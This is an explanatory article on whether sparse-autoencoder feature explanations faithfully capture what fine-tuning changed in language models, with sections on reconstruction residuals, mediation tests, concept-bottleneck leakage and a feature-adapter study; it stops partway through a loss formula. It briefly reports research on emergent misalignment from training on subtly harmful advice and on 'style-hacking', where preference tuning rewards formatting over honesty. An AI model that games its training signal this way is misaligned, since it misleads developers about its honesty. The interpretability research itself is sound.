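# Are feature-level explanations of fine-tuning faithful to what actually changed?

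## What a feature-level explanation of fine-tuning claims

Fine-tuning is extra training that changes the behaviour of an existing language model. Developers start with a base model, usually one trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as polite answers or refusals of dangerous requests. A feature-level explanation describes how the fine-tuned model differs from the base model in terms of features, which are directions inside the network that researchers have extracted and given short names. For example, an explanation might be that training turned up formatting and turned down honesty.

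Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is called model diffing. According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page, the phrase first appeared in a post on the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and a team at the AI company Anthropic later popularised it. The term is an analogy to software review, where a programmer reads only the lines that changed. Unlike a software diff, however, a list of features does not include every change.

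Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts x paired with desired responses y. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) writes the quantity that training lowers as −Σ log p(y | x), which is small when the model gives the desired responses a high probability. Other kinds of fine-tuning use comparisons between responses or a numerical reward. All of them produce new values for a billion or more weights, hardly any of which means anything on its own, so researchers mostly look for the change in what the network computes.

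### Activations and dictionaries

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Most work on fine-tuning takes its activations from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a layer multiplies the stream by one matrix of weights to get its input, and multiplies its output by another before adding it to the stream. They also point out that no coordinates of the stream are special, because the model behaves exactly the same if you rotate the whole space and rotate every matrix that touches it to match. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate, such as coordinate 512, to represent anything, and anyone who wants to divide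 an activation into parts with names first has to find the directions that correspond to those parts.

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary, meaning a large set of directions, a few of which add up to roughly any one activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early application to language models. A recent release by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives the standard form. For an activation h, with letters changed for brevity:

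encoder: z = σ(Eh + a)

decoder: ĥ = Dz + b

loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The encoder turns the activation into a list z of feature activations. The function σ sets most of them to zero, for instance by cutting off everything below a threshold. The decoder multiplies each remaining zᵢ by its direction dᵢ, a column of D, and adds the results to a constant b to produce ĥ, a copy of the original activation. Training lowers the squared error of ĥ, while a penalty on the total strength of the features, with weight λ, keeps few of them active. Some versions penalise the number of active features instead. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has numbers. Chopra's model has 1,152 numbers per activation, and the dictionaries for it hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features.

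A feature is a direction together with the rule for when it is active. Its label is added afterwards, usually by another language model that is given passages where the feature is most active and writes a short description. The loss does not depend on the labels or on what the model later does with h.

### From two models to a story

The OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) described a method that others have since adopted. Researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on prompts that bring out the new behaviour, pass both models' activations through one dictionary, and average each feature's activation over the tokens. They rank the features by activation shift, which is the difference between the two models' averages, then test the top features by intervention and read the labels of those that pass. Wang and colleagues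 used ranking alone to cut 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates. They trained their dictionary on text from before fine-tuning; an alternative is the crosscoder, which learns from both models at once.

The ranking depends on which model the fine-tuned one is compared with. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) followed the recipe for models trained on subtly harmful advice, but subtracted the averages of a model trained on good advice in the same field. This was meant to cancel shifts caused by the medical or legal content itself. They took feature labels from the public library Neuronpedia or had GPT-5-mini write them. Most of the 200 features at either end of the ranking had no visible connection with harm or safety and instead tracked particular tokens or the layout of a conversation. The team picked about 30 features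 per model for testing. A feature-level explanation thus draws on a selection from the ranking, and the selected labels give a tidier picture than the full ranking does.

Chopra's study gives a feature-level account of fine-tuning without any intervention on behaviour. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks and kept the base model's dictionary frozen. The raw activations changed little in direction. Their cosine similarity before and after training, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed at 0.96 or above. The feature activations changed much more, with similarity falling to 0.557 at layer 22 after training on a language-inference task. Chopra then looked up labels for the features that changed most and had GPT-5.4-mini sort them into seven groups, including persona, code and safety.

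Chopra interprets the fall in similarity as a real shift in representation because the dictionary stayed fixed, but this is only partly convincing. The activations did change, but a dictionary with thresholds can turn a small change into a large one. For example, a feature with a threshold of 1 jumps from 0 to 1.01 when its input rises from 0.99 to 1.01. No stage of Chopra's pipeline measures the model's output, so it doesn't test whether anything later in the network depends on such a jump.

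### What the features leave over

No dictionary copies activations perfectly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, keep the books straight by writing the error in as a term of its own:

h = Σ zᵢdᵢ + b + e

Here e is the reconstruction residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Now write this once for the base model and once for the fine-tuned model, at the same token of the same text and with the same dictionary, and subtract. The constant b drops out:

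Δh = Σ Δzᵢdᵢ + Δe

The change in the activation equals the sum of each feature's change Δzᵢ times its direction, plus the change in the reconstruction residual. The same equation holds for averages over many tokens, with activation shifts in place of the Δzᵢ.

This identity is exact because e is defined as whatever the features leave out. It would hold even for a dictionary of random directions, so it is not evidence that the features describe what changed. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on what Δe contains and how it affects the rest of the model.

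Suppose fine-tuning changes a three-coordinate activation by (3, 0, 1), and the dictionary has two features, which point along the first and second axes. Feature 1 rises by 3, feature 2 does not change, and the reconstruction residual changes by (0, 0, 1). The squared length of the whole change is 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, and the features capture 9/10 of it. This is a good dictionary by the usual standard, but its features miss the change along the third axis.

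Suppose a later layer takes a weighted sum of the activation, with weights (0.1, 0, 2). The features contribute 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to the change in that layer's input, and the reconstruction residual contributes 2 × 1 = 2.0, or 87% of the total of 2.3. An analyst who named feature 1 as the largest change would be correct but would have explained 13% of the effect.

Squared error weights a direction by how much the activation varies along it, but the direction's effect on a later layer depends on that layer's weights. He and colleagues acknowledge that their reconstruction score ignores the downstream effect of errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews two experiments on real models in which variance did not match effect on the output. In one, a dictionary had 593 features clustered around a single high-variance direction, although disrupting that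 direction after the first token barely changed the output. In the other, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, which held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. Replacing the small component with that of a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they exchanged the remainder instead.

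Marks and colleagues report that the reconstruction residual of their dictionaries accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance, but we can't infer its share of the effect from that figure. The later layers of a real network are also nonlinear, so contributions may not simply add up as 0.3 and 2.0 do. Measuring the residual's effect therefore requires intervening on the network.

### Three claims in one sentence

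"Training turned down honesty" can be a description, meaning that the feature labelled "honesty" was less active on these prompts after training. It can also be a claim about mediation, that training changed the model's behaviour through this drop in activity. Or it can be a claim about computation, that training altered the weights in a way that lowers this feature, and that the model behaves differently as a result. People switch between these meanings without noticing, although each requires different evidence.

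Average feature activations on the same prompts are the right evidence for the description, provided that the shift recurs on new prompts and the label is accurate. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) say a label should predict when the feature is active on unseen text, including near misses, in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. A label that fits only the passages it came from is weak support even for a description.

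No amount of such evidence establishes mediation. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves this for a broad class of cases. Natural prompts vary activations along only some directions, so two networks can agree on every activation those prompts produce but respond differently to a push in another direction. Every correlation, average or ranking computed from the prompts would be the same for both networks, even though the push affects them differently. This is a practical concern because, in the paper's groups of at most eleven prompts, nearly all of a typical push lay outside the directions observed.

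When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, a linear fit to observed activations correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 17 to 35% of cases where there was an effect. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activation, were correct in 91 to 97%. Guo and colleagues studied features within one model, not shifts between two, but an activation shift is also just a difference of observed averages. Vetter and colleagues, who did compare models, found no correlation between a feature's rank by activation shift and its power to change behaviour.

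### Tests of mediation

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αdᵢ. Ablation removes the feature's contribution, so that h becomes h − zᵢdᵢ, though some researchers set the feature to its average value instead of zero. Both edits should leave the reconstruction residual e in place. If an experimenter replaces the whole activation with an edited reconstruction from the dictionary, e is lost too, and, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, the measured effect combines the effect of editing the feature with the effect of losing e.

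With these tools, researchers can test whether a set of feature changes is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. The set is sufficient if adding it to the base model produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it from the fine-tuned model eliminates the behaviour. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) set out tests of both for dictionary reconstructions within a single model. For fine-tuning, a natural score is the share of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models that the changes close. If the base model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the fine-tuned model 32%, and the base model with the feature changes added 17%, the changes close half the gap.

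Where no single behaviour is at issue, researchers often use KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's next-token probabilities P are from another's, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)), over all tokens t

The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' next-token distributions is zero when the two are identical. If the fine-tuned model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. Adding a good set of feature changes to the base model should bring it close to zero. This measure doesn't require choosing a behaviour to test, but a change that appears on only one token in ten thousand hardly moves the average.

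Steering tests are easier to pass because the experimenter chooses the steering strength. Wang and colleagues raised the strength for each feature as far as they could without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. This is a sensible way to find powerful features, but it does not show that the change made by training was enough to produce the behavior, since training may have moved the same feature by a small fraction of that amount. A proper test of sufficiency adds the measured change, Δzᵢdᵢ.

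An edit can also change the output through a pathway that the unedited model doesn't use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which one direction, u, tracks a concept but has no effect on the output, while another, v, is normally inactive but can strongly affect it. Suppose u and v are perpendicular and of equal length, and an experimenter copies the activation along u + v from one prompt into a run on another. Half of the difference along u then appears along v and changes the answer, even though the mechanism this suggests does not exist in the unedited model. An experiment can also make a feature that the model uses look unnecessary, because removing one of two pathways that do the same job leaves the output unchanged.

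Sufficiency and necessity therefore depend on the size of the edit, the prompts and the kind of edit. If a set of feature changes passes both tests at the size produced by training, with the reconstruction residual left unchanged, that is strong evidence that those changes mediate the behavioural change. An explanation is faithful if the feature changes it names mediate the behavioural change in the fine-tuned model itself.

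### Weights and stand-ins

Even a faithful explanation does not settle the claim about computation. A feature may rise because one layer now writes it more strongly, or because an earlier layer reacts differently to the prompt, and the activation shift is the same in both cases. Some changes produce no shift. In the toy case, the activation could be (3, 0, 1) both before and after training, while training changes the later layer's weights from (0.1, 0, 2) to (1, 0, 2). What the layer receives would then go from 2.3 to 5.0, even though every feature at that point in the network is exactly as active as before. Finding this change requires looking at the weights, for example by restoring the old weights of one layer at a time. Shi and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a faithful account of the mechanism should also predict the results of interventions that nobody used in building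 it.

An explanation can also go wrong by describing a different model. A stand-in is often convenient to work with, such as a network in which the dictionary's copy ĥ replaces the activation h, or one in which the base model stays frozen and training can only strengthen or weaken its features. But a stand-in can match the original's behaviour through different computations. Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries trained to minimise the KL divergence between the outputs of the original model and those of the model with ĥ in place. The outputs stayed close, but the two models computed them differently.

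The toy case shows how large the discrepancy can be. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a change of 3 along the first axis and 1 along the third, which together changed the later layer's input by 2.3. A stand-in that can adjust only the two features cannot make the change along the third axis, so it has to raise feature 1 by 23 to get the same 2.3 through a weight of 0.1. The explanation "Training works by a very large increase in feature 1" is then true of the stand-in, and any test run on the stand-in would confirm it, but it is false of the model that went through ordinary fine-tuning.

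## Concept bottleneck models: when named concepts carry unnamed information

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a list of human-chosen concepts and then makes its final prediction from that list alone. For example, it might predict whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs and several other signs, then grade the arthritis from those predictions. Feature-level explanations rely on the assumption that a named number carries only what its name describes. Concept bottleneck models are a good place to test this assumption, although most of them classify images. They should also be an easier case than a dictionary, because people choose the concepts in advance, the network is trained to match them, and the basic design has no reconstruction residual through which other information could pass.

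### From input to concepts to prediction

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) writes the design as f(g(x)). The concept predictor g turns an input x into a list of numbers ĉ, one for each concept, and the label predictor f turns ĉ into the final answer. Training requires examples that come with both the correct label y and the true concepts c. With L_c for the error on the concepts and L_y for the error on the label, there are three ways to train:

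independent: g minimises L_c(g(x), c), and f minimises L_y(f(c), y)

sequential: g minimises L_c(g(x), c), and then f minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y)

joint: f and g together minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c)

In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and receives the concept predictor's output only at test time. In sequential training, it learns from that output, but the concept predictor is trained without the labels. In joint training, the label error also updates the concept predictor, and λ sets the weight of concept error relative to label error.

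The designer also has to decide what the label predictor receives. A hard model passes on each concept rounded to 0 or 1, while a soft model passes on its probability, which usually makes the final predictions more accurate. Either way, a user can read the concepts as the reason for a prediction, and can intervene by replacing a wrong concept with its true value, which should improve the prediction.

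### How a concept comes to carry something else

Suppose two pictures score 0.61 and 0.64 for the concept "fur". Both scores round to "yes", so a hard model treats the pictures alike. A soft model passes the scores themselves to the label predictor, which, with enough examples, can learn to call anything above 0.625 a cat and anything below it a dog. The difference of 0.03 then determines the label, although both animals have fur. Leakage is this passing of information through a named concept when the information isn't part of the concept's meaning.

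Such gaps can appear even if nothing in training rewards them. A classifier's probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it keeps some of the layout of the data. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a small dataset that makes this visible. Their points come from four clusters in a plane:

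| Cluster centre | Concept | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The concept is useless for predicting the label, since each of its values covers one cluster of each label. Suppose the concept predictor uses only the second coordinate, t, and outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Its outputs for the four cluster centres are 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Rounding turns these into 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the label predictor can do no better than chance. Without rounding, it can learn that values near 0.12 and 0.73 go with label 0 and the other two with label 1. In the experiment, label accuracy was 0.856 with soft (unrounded) concepts and 0.495 with hard (rounded) ones.

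Joint training adds an incentive to encode unnamed information in the concept scores. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. The concept predictor can learn to rate "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can learn to compare the two. With the usual logarithmic loss, lowering the predicted probability of a correct "fur" from 0.64 to 0.61 raises the concept loss by 0.048 (from 0.446 to 0.494), while telling apart two equally common animals lowers the label loss by up to ln 2, or 0.693. The total loss can therefore fall even when the concept loss has a weight of λ = 1, and at λ = 0.01 the weighted increase is only about 0.0005.

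A user who sets "fur" to 1 corrects the concept but erases the extra information encoded in its value. The label predictor relied on that information, so its final answer can get worse.

Rounding every concept value would stop this leakage, but it would also discard legitimate information about how unsure the model is about each concept. Lockhart and colleagues made another dataset in which this uncertainty predicts the label, and accuracy with hard concepts was only 0.519. They then ran the concept predictor repeatedly with random neurons switched off, rounded each answer, and averaged the results. Accuracy rose to 0.952 on that dataset and stayed at 0.497 on the four clusters, where there was no legitimate information to recover. So a soft concept can be informative without leaking, though distinguishing legitimate information from leakage takes some care.

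### The founding experiments

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first demonstrations. It used 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts and a standard arthritis grade as the label. The researchers shrank the bottleneck to a single concept, trained a separate model for each of the ten, and compared each model with a predictor given only that concept's true value. If the bottleneck carried only the named concept, the model could hardly do better than this predictor.

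With a single concept, the jointly trained models had an error of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for a predictor given the concept's true value. Using all ten concepts lowered the joint model's error only to 0.42, while the predictor's error fell to 0.16 with all ten true values. The joint model was evidently getting most of its information about the grade through whichever concept was available, regardless of what that concept was named. Independent and sequential models stayed much closer to the true-concept predictor.

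Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. This is weaker evidence because, as Margeloiu and colleagues concede, saliency methods may be unsuited to the task.

Keeping the labels away from the concept predictor, as their results suggested, is not enough to keep other information out of the concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this a month later with images of handwritten digits. The task was to decide whether each digit was odd or even, using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was "no" for every image, and a label predictor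 that used only those values would be right half the time. With sequential training and soft concepts, the label predictor was right 69% of the time.

The explanation is geometric. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images vary most, and that position is enough to predict whether the digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The low probability that the concept predictor assigned to a 4 therefore partly measured where the image lay relative to the others.

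Mahinpei and colleagues went on to replace the concepts with meaningless ones. They cut the space of images with random planes, called one side of each plane "true", and again predicted odd or even, this time from the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A model that sees all 784 pixels reaches 99% accuracy. The difference between the columns is leakage, and it grows with the number of concepts. A hard concept strictly leaks nothing, because it conveys only which side of the plane an image is on. But the hard column shows that a hundred meaningless concepts still predict the label fairly well, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts mean anything.

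In a further test, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that the task needed. The label was "yes" if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had named concepts for only two. Those two determine the label half the time and leave a coin toss otherwise, so a model using only that information could not exceed 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two concepts had come to predict the missing third fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The researchers then added an unnamed unit to the model, hoping it would represent the missing concept. It did not do so reliably, and the named concepts still carried extra information. The label predictor's weights also made one of the concepts appear more important than it was.

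Havasi and colleagues measured the cost on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts:

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

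In the most striking row, λ = 0.01, the model gets every concept right in only 0.1% of pictures but usually names the species. The 0.1% overstates the damage a little, because a model that got each of the 112 concepts right 94% of the time would also score about 0.1% if its errors were independent. The intervention results are stronger evidence, because when Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, the sequential and joint soft models quickly got worse, while the hard and independent models improved.

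The concept set in this experiment was complete, meaning that the concepts contained everything in the picture that bears on the species. Leakage therefore made up for a limitation of the concept predictor rather than for missing concepts. An ordinary concept predictor treats each concept separately, so it cannot represent that, say, fur and scales exclude each other, but a soft label predictor can learn such patterns from the probabilities. The model in the last row predicts each concept based on the ones before it, so it gains little from leakage.

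For incomplete concept sets, Havasi and colleagues added a side channel, a group of unnamed binary units that carry the information the concepts lack. They scored completeness as I(y; c) / I(y; c, x), where y is the label, c the concepts, x the input, and I mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A score of 1 means that the concepts contain all the information the input provides about the label. The method puts unnamed information in a known place and estimates how much there is, but the model can still use it.

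### Measuring leakage

Several groups have proposed ways to measure leakage directly. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as the information that the predicted concepts hold about the label beyond what the true concepts hold:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts are known. Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. They then subtract the second classifier's average loss from the first's to estimate the leakage. If the first has a loss of 0.60 and the second 0.45, the estimated leakage is 0.15.

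All tests of the measure used artificial data, with the true leakage set at 30 levels in the main experiment. The estimates mostly fell when the true leakage fell, but they depended on the type of classifier. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable, while random forests often produced negative values, which mutual information cannot have. In a small extra experiment with jointly trained models, leakage went down as λ went up, as the theory predicts.

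Other measures apply to one concept at a time. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the two usual definitions. A predicted concept has task leakage when it carries more information about the label than the true concept does, or I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y). It has inter-concept leakage when it carries more information about another concept than the true concept does, or I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ).

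A two-concept OR task shows how much these measures can differ. Let A and B be independent concepts, each present half the time, and let the label be "yes" if at least one is present. Suppose the model outputs 0.9 for A whenever A is present. When A is absent, it outputs 0.2 if B is present and 0.1 if B is also absent. Rounding these outputs always gives the correct value for A. But the unrounded output for A alone determines the label, because it is 0.1 only when both concepts are absent.

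The true value of A carries 0.311 bits about the label and the model's output for A carries 0.811, so task leakage is 0.5 bits. The output for A also carries 0.5 bits about B, while the true A carries none, so inter-concept leakage is also 0.5 bits. Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives exactly zero, because the true A and B already determine the label and the predicted concepts can add nothing. It can't detect that concepts have swapped contents as long as the set as a whole is complete.

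The one-at-a-time measures can also miss leakage. Suppose the label is unrelated to A and B. The model nudges its output for A up or down depending on an irrelevant detail of the picture, then nudges B in the same direction if the label is "yes" and in the opposite direction if it is "no". Neither output alone carries information about the label, so both leakage scores are zero. The measure that takes all concepts together would register the leakage, because comparing the two outputs identifies the label exactly.

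All three quantities describe what information the predicted concepts contain, but only an intervention can show whether the model's own label predictor uses it. Correlations could not establish mediation in language models for the same reason.

### Is leakage a fault?

Most of this literature treats leakage as a defect, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2026) do in the title of their paper, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. A model can predict the concepts accurately while the same numbers also carry other information, so accuracy doesn't guarantee a bottleneck. Correcting one of those numbers may then also affect the model in ways the user did not intend.

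Espinosa Zarlenga's June 2026 paper defends some leakage. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. A model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales will do badly unless the missing information can reach the label predictor, and few people will accept a large loss of accuracy to keep unnamed information out. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore proposes that leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the representation preserves the information about the label that is in the input but not in the concepts. Localisation means that a concept's contribution to the label is contained in the part of the representation that a user overwrites when correcting that concept. To encourage both, training also penalises the label error that remains when all concepts are set to their true values.

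The main example is a bird classifier with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units. With the penalty, it identified the species 73.31% of the time, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained model that had only the concepts. It predicted the concepts about equally well (an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939) and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, almost as many as for two independent models trained from different random starts (4.45). Without the penalty, 2.01 were the same.

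On this basis Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model should count as less interpretable. The weights are not enough to settle this, because 500 small ones can together outweigh five large ones, and their effect also depends on how strongly the units are active. The accuracy gain of almost 26 points is a better guide, because it means that in many pictures the named concepts would not have been enough and unnamed information made the difference. Espinosa Zarlenga falls back on the argument that a partial explanation is still useful. That is fair for a doctor who wants an accurate grade and some reasons for it, but someone who wants to know what produced a particular answer may need the information that the explanation leaves out.

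In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept training and overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond sensibly to corrections, and the neurons learned to predict their assigned concepts with an AUC of 0.81. A model can thus learn to behave well under intervention from being intervened on during training.

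*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, weakens the defence by proving that the two conditions do not make corrections safe. Correcting a concept can raise the expected error by any amount, even when localisation is perfect and the shortfall in sufficiency is arbitrarily small.

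The label predictor learns to use the concepts and the side channel together, including the concept predictor's mistakes, so correcting a concept can make the answer wrong. Suppose the model adds a concept and a side-channel value, and the correct answer is 1. The concept is truly 1, but the model predicts 0, and the side channel has learned to supply the missing 1, so the sum is right. If a user corrects the concept to 1 and leaves the side channel alone, the sum becomes 2.

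Verghese and colleagues also ran experiments, because an existence proof doesn't show how often this happens. They drew 80 sets of 50 concepts for the bird photographs, trained models with a side channel on each set, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some stage than with no corrections at all. Real users would mostly stop at an intermediate stage, since nobody checks every concept. Adding a penalty on any single correction that increases the error reduced the share of orders with such a stage to 51.4%, with almost no effect on accuracy.

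The percentages overstate the problem because they count any increase in average error as harm, however small. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty alone, the worst stage on a path raised the error by 0.0054 on average. Without either penalty, correcting all 50 concepts raised it by 0.0198. Harm also increased as the named concepts covered less of what the task required. This is evidence against the defence of leakage, which recommends it for exactly those cases.

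The two sides disagree mainly about the model's purpose. Both accept that unnamed information gets through, and that it is useful when the named concepts are incomplete. Controlled leakage is a sensible compromise if the aim is an accurate model that accepts advice. But an explanation of fine-tuning aims to identify which changes produced the new behaviour, and leakage makes that explanation less reliable even when it improves the model.

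### What carries over to dictionaries

A feature's activation zᵢ is a soft concept. Later layers receive zᵢ times the feature's direction, so they can respond to the size of zᵢ as well as to whether the feature is active. Suppose a feature labelled "apology" averages 2.0 before fine-tuning and 2.6 after it, on the same tokens. The higher value may mark something else that later layers use, such as a medical question, and the model may apologise no more than before. A summary saying that training increased apology would then be misleading. The information may also lie in the relation between several features, as with "fur" and "tail", and then no single label can describe it.

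One could adapt the rounding experiment by replacing every nonzero value of the feature with its average value when active, then measuring how much of the behavioural change remains. If most of it remains, the exact values were not important. A large loss would be ambiguous, because intensity can be a proper part of a concept, as uncertainty was in Lockhart and colleagues' second dataset.

Labels can also be narrower than the features they describe. They are based on the passages where a feature is most active, and the prompts in a fine-tuning study may contain nothing similar. The "is a 4" unit is an extreme example, because neither the training nor the test images contained any 4s, so its name described nothing that it responded to. A sparse autoencoder's threshold reduces this problem by removing many weak activations like those that leaked information in the digit task, but it doesn't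 help when a feature is strongly active for a reason its label omits.

The reconstruction residual corresponds to the side channel, and later layers always receive it because they receive the whole activation. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score corresponds to the share of the behavioural gap closed by the feature changes.

The advice to leave the reconstruction residual in place during steering and ablation is still right, but the result on harmful corrections also complicates it. Changing a feature while holding the residual fixed is the same operation as correcting a concept while holding the side channel fixed, and it can create a combination of feature and residual that the model never produces by itself. If ablating a feature ruins a behaviour, the feature may have been carrying that behaviour, or the network may have failed because the feature and residual no longer matched.

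Feature dictionaries differ from concept bottleneck models in how they are trained. Researchers fit a dictionary to a network that already exists, so the network's training never rewarded it for encoding extra information in the dictionary's coefficients, as joint training can. Only the geometric kind of leakage remains, unless someone fine-tunes the model through the features themselves, as a feature adapter does. For the same reason, a language model has normally not been trained to respond sensibly to edits of its features, so it may not respond to corrections as well as the models Espinosa Zarlenga trained to do so. Espinosa Zarlenga likens localisation to the aim of dictionary research that each feature should respond to one concept, but an ordinary dictionary lacks the penalty that produced localisation in the bird models.

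Dictionary labels also aren't training targets, so they have no true values to compare with. A concept bottleneck model has a true value for "fur" in every training picture, and all the measures of leakage compare the predicted value with it. To apply these measures to a dictionary, researchers would first have to use people or another model to judge whether each label holds for each text. A bottleneck model that predicts fur on a snake has made a mistake, but if a feature labelled "apology" is active on a medical question, the label is wrong, because the feature is doing what it always did.

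## Preference tuning through a feature adapter: did training reward style over honesty?

Preference tuning is fine-tuning on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as better. Developers use it to make models more helpful, honest and safe, but a model can also lower its training loss by copying anything else the better responses share, such as headings and bulleted lists. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) reported that this is largely what happens. They trained two small language models through a feature adapter, a network that can change a model only by raising or lowering the features in a dictionary. The adapter relied much more on features for punctuation and formatting than on features for concepts such as honesty, a pattern they call style-hacking.

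An adapter outputs a list of feature changes, whereas researchers comparing two ordinary models have to infer which features matter. But the adapted model is only a stand-in for an ordinarily fine-tuned one. Its training also passes through the named features, as in jointly trained concept bottleneck models, which had the worst leakage.

### How the adapter works

The method's full name is Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), although it learns from a fixed set of response pairs. Ferrao and colleagues froze Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it and attached an adapter at layer 12. Both are chat-trained Google models, with about 2 and 9 billion weights. The researchers used public dictionaries with roughly 65,000 features for the 2B model and 16,000 for the 9B model.

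The adapter reads the activation h, computes one number aᵢ for each feature, and shrinks it towards zero by a learned threshold τᵢ:

a = Wh + c

vᵢ = sign(aᵢ) · max(|aᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.8 becomes 0.3, −0.8 becomes −0.3, and 0.4 becomes 0. The adapter can therefore raise a feature, lower it or leave it alone. The method adds this steering vector v to the feature activations z, sets any negative results to zero, and decodes:

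z′ = max(z + v, 0)

h′ = Dz′ + b + (h − Dz − b) = h + D(z′ − z)

The bracketed term is the reconstruction residual, which the method adds back unchanged. The last term in Δh = Σ Δzᵢdᵢ + Δe is therefore zero at this layer, so the feature changes account for the whole change in the activation. Ordinary fine-tuning can also change the residual.

The training loss is SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization). For a prompt x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂, it is

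m = β [log π(y₁ | x)/|y₁| − log π(y₂ | x)/|y₂|]

loss = −log σ(m − γ)

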